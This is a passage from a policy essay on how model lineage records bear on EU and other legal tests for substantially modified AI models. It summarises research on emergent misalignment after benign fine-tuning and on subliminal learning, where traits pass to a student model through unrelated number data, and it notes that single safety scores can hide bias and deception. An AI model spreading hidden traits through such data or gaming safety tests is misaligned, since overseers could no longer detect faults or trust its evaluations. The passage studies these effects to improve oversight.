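However, a model may give misaligned answers even after fine-tuning on data that looks harmless. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports that models fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences and on crude toilet humour gave misaligned answers in 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of coherent responses, respectively. An earlier study found about the same rates with deliberately bad code. The rates are low, and they depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as misaligned.

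Other researchers have found the effect fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. No legal record includes the average length of a training example.

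The test results in the record can also be misleading. Most studies follow Betley and colleagues in reporting a single rate of bad answers to a short list of questions. Across the eight models Domingues and colleagues studied, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on that list but still increased discrimination. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score in the table above, but its score for deception was 0.425. A single "safety score" before and after fine-tuning would therefore be poor evidence that a hiring tool still treats applicants the same way.

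### Why the ancestor's name matters

Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, trained a "student" on the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

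Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with a Qwen model in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training, and in 50 per cent after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. An inspector reading the dataset would have found only 10,000 lists of numbers, with no mention of wolves.

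Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models that started from different random weights. Their explanation is that when two models have the same starting point, learning to copy one's outputs on any subject pulls the other towards it in general. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models for which they knew the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted how often the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

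| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require shared ancestry, but it is far stronger with it. Larger models seem to fit the pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even a skill can pass this way. A Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions, while a Nemotron model did not improve.

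Suppose the applicant-ranking company uses version 1.0 to write practice job applications, removes any that mention career breaks, and trains version 2.0 on the rest, starting from the same base model. If version 1.0 had learned to mark down career breaks, version 2.0 might learn to do the same from data that never mentions them. Nobody seems to have tested this for hiring, and an animal preference is a much simpler trait. But the risk is a good reason to record which model generated any synthetic data and which base model the generator came from. If the generator and the new model share a base model, the inspector should test the new model for the generator's known faults as well as read the data.

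The fine-tuning method also matters, but the evidence on it conflicts. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at medium adapter widths and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million parameters. An inspector therefore can't yet take a record that all parameters changed as evidence that the effect is absent.

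### Two models with the same record

Even a record with the right parent, data and method isn't enough to establish how a model behaves, because the same procedure can produce different models. Choi and colleagues call the procedure a "recipe" and each model one sample from it. One recipe missed the required score of 0.70 in 12 of 59 runs, while most of the other runs scored about 0.97. The average was 0.88, though almost no run scored near that. The records of the best and worst runs would differ only in the random seed and the fingerprint.

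An average score can hide frequent failures. Of 36 recipes, 27 had an average above the required score, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. Only three of the 300 public model cards that Choi and colleagues surveyed included results from more than one run, and none included a failure rate. They propose recording the number of runs and failures on a "recipe card", which also lists the required score and who accepted the risk.

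The applicant-ranking company recorded four runs, one of which missed its accuracy target. By the statistical method on the recipe cards, one failure in four is compatible, at 90 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 68 per cent. That possible failure rate is not evidence against the model on sale, because the company tested that exact file, but it makes the record weak evidence about the next retraining.

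Past runs are even weaker evidence when the training data is new. Choi and colleagues found that a training procedure that never failed in 59 runs on question answering failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. Quarterly applications for the same shop jobs will differ much less than question answering and dialogue do, but a recession or a new employer could change them considerably.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the accuracy that users can expect. Choi and colleagues conclude from this that, when a provider keeps retraining its system, the declared accuracy is a property of the recipe and not of one file. The Act does not say so explicitly. Their reading would give the company a reason to run its recipe 22 times before its first sale, which would take around 1,600 chip-hours at about 71 per run. That seems reasonable for a tool that ranks thousands of people,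 though not for every hobby project.

### The case for a compute line

The Commission could accept all this evidence and still defend the one-third test, because the test is meant to allocate paperwork and a company can apply it before renting any chips. A company can apply a test of behaviour only after training. Runs differ so much that it could follow the same plan twice and be the provider of a new model after only one of the runs, so it couldn't budget for compliance in advance.

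Behavioural tests are also easier to dispute. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their conclusions depended on which safety questions they used and which program judged the answers. One of these programs marked many meaningless single-letter replies as unsafe. A company that wanted to stay below a behavioural threshold could try several tests and report only the most favourable result.

These are strong arguments for using a fixed compute threshold to assign paperwork, but they are weaker when the threshold also decides who must assess new risks, because compute is a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg's consequence scan is meant to cover that case.

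The threshold also excludes compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal thresholds and finds that none counts the computation a model uses to produce its answers. A company can often make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each question, without adding any operations to its lineage record.

The compute needed for testing is a weaker argument for the line than it first appears. Domingues and colleagues' tests have 3,202 items, so ten answers to each would make about 32,000 answers. At 300 tokens per answer, testing both the base model and the company's version would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 2 per cent of the compute used in the company's small fine-tuning run, before counting the models that judge the answers. Agreeing on the questions and the judge is harder than supplying the compute.

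It is probably best to keep using the compute line to decide who must file, and to add one field to the record for the results of a fixed public set of tests, run on both the parent and the modified model. The results need not trigger any duty at first. Over a year or two, they would give the Commission the data that Pacchiardi and colleagues lacked on how many models would become new ones under each possible threshold.

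*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample record of this kind. After an update to a medical model, the share of cases in which it recommended urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. An inspector would find this much more useful than a token count. The record lists the drop as evidence for the AI Act's test of substantial modification, and notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold and that the decision is a legal one.

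### Which fields answer which legal test

In the table below, a field "settles" a test if two inspectors with the same accurate record should reach the same answer. It "hints" if it gives them a reason to run tests or ask questions. It is "silent" if the answer is not in the record.

| Legal trigger | Field that informs it | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: modification above a third of the base model's compute | Compute; base model's compute | Settles | Unclear for chains of modifiers, merging and reinforcement learning |
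| EU: significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk | Data; method; evaluations | Hints | No agreed tests or threshold |
| EU: systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute; earlier ancestry | Settles | Settles the presumption, not the actual risk |
| EU: outside modifier or original provider | Maker | Settles | Unclear when a customer fine-tunes through the provider's interface |
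| EU: new intended purpose for a high-risk system | Purpose | Hints | Covers the seller's intentions, not what customers do |
| EU: unplanned change that affects compliance | Evaluations before and after | Hints | "Affected" has no number |
| EU: the same, through a new prompt, setting or reviewer | None | Silent | The weights and their lineage stay the same |
| EU: change planned in the first assessment | Planned changes; evaluations | Settles | Only if the plan has numerical limits |
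| US medical devices: possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness | Data; evaluations | Hints | Depends on the manufacturer's risk analysis |
| US medical devices: new claim for the same weights | None | Silent | The evidence is in the marketing |
| Canadian banks: material change to a model | Evaluations on fixed past cases | Settles | Only if the bank has set a numerical criterion |
| Vehicles: update that affects an approval | Fingerprint | Hints | Shows that the software changed, not whether the approval still covers it |
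| California AB 2013: fine-tuning that materially changes a system | Data; evaluations | Hints | The data field supplies most of the notice itself |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: more than 10²⁶ operations | Compute of the model and its ancestors | Settles | Only if the base model's compute counts and is known |
| Colorado: update that materially affects results | Evaluations | Hints | No numerical threshold |
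| China: direct use of a model that the authorities have accepted | Parent; method | Settles | The product must use the accepted weights unchanged |
| South Korea: significant change in the AI's functions | Purpose; evaluations | Hints | Unclear whether different scores count as a different function |
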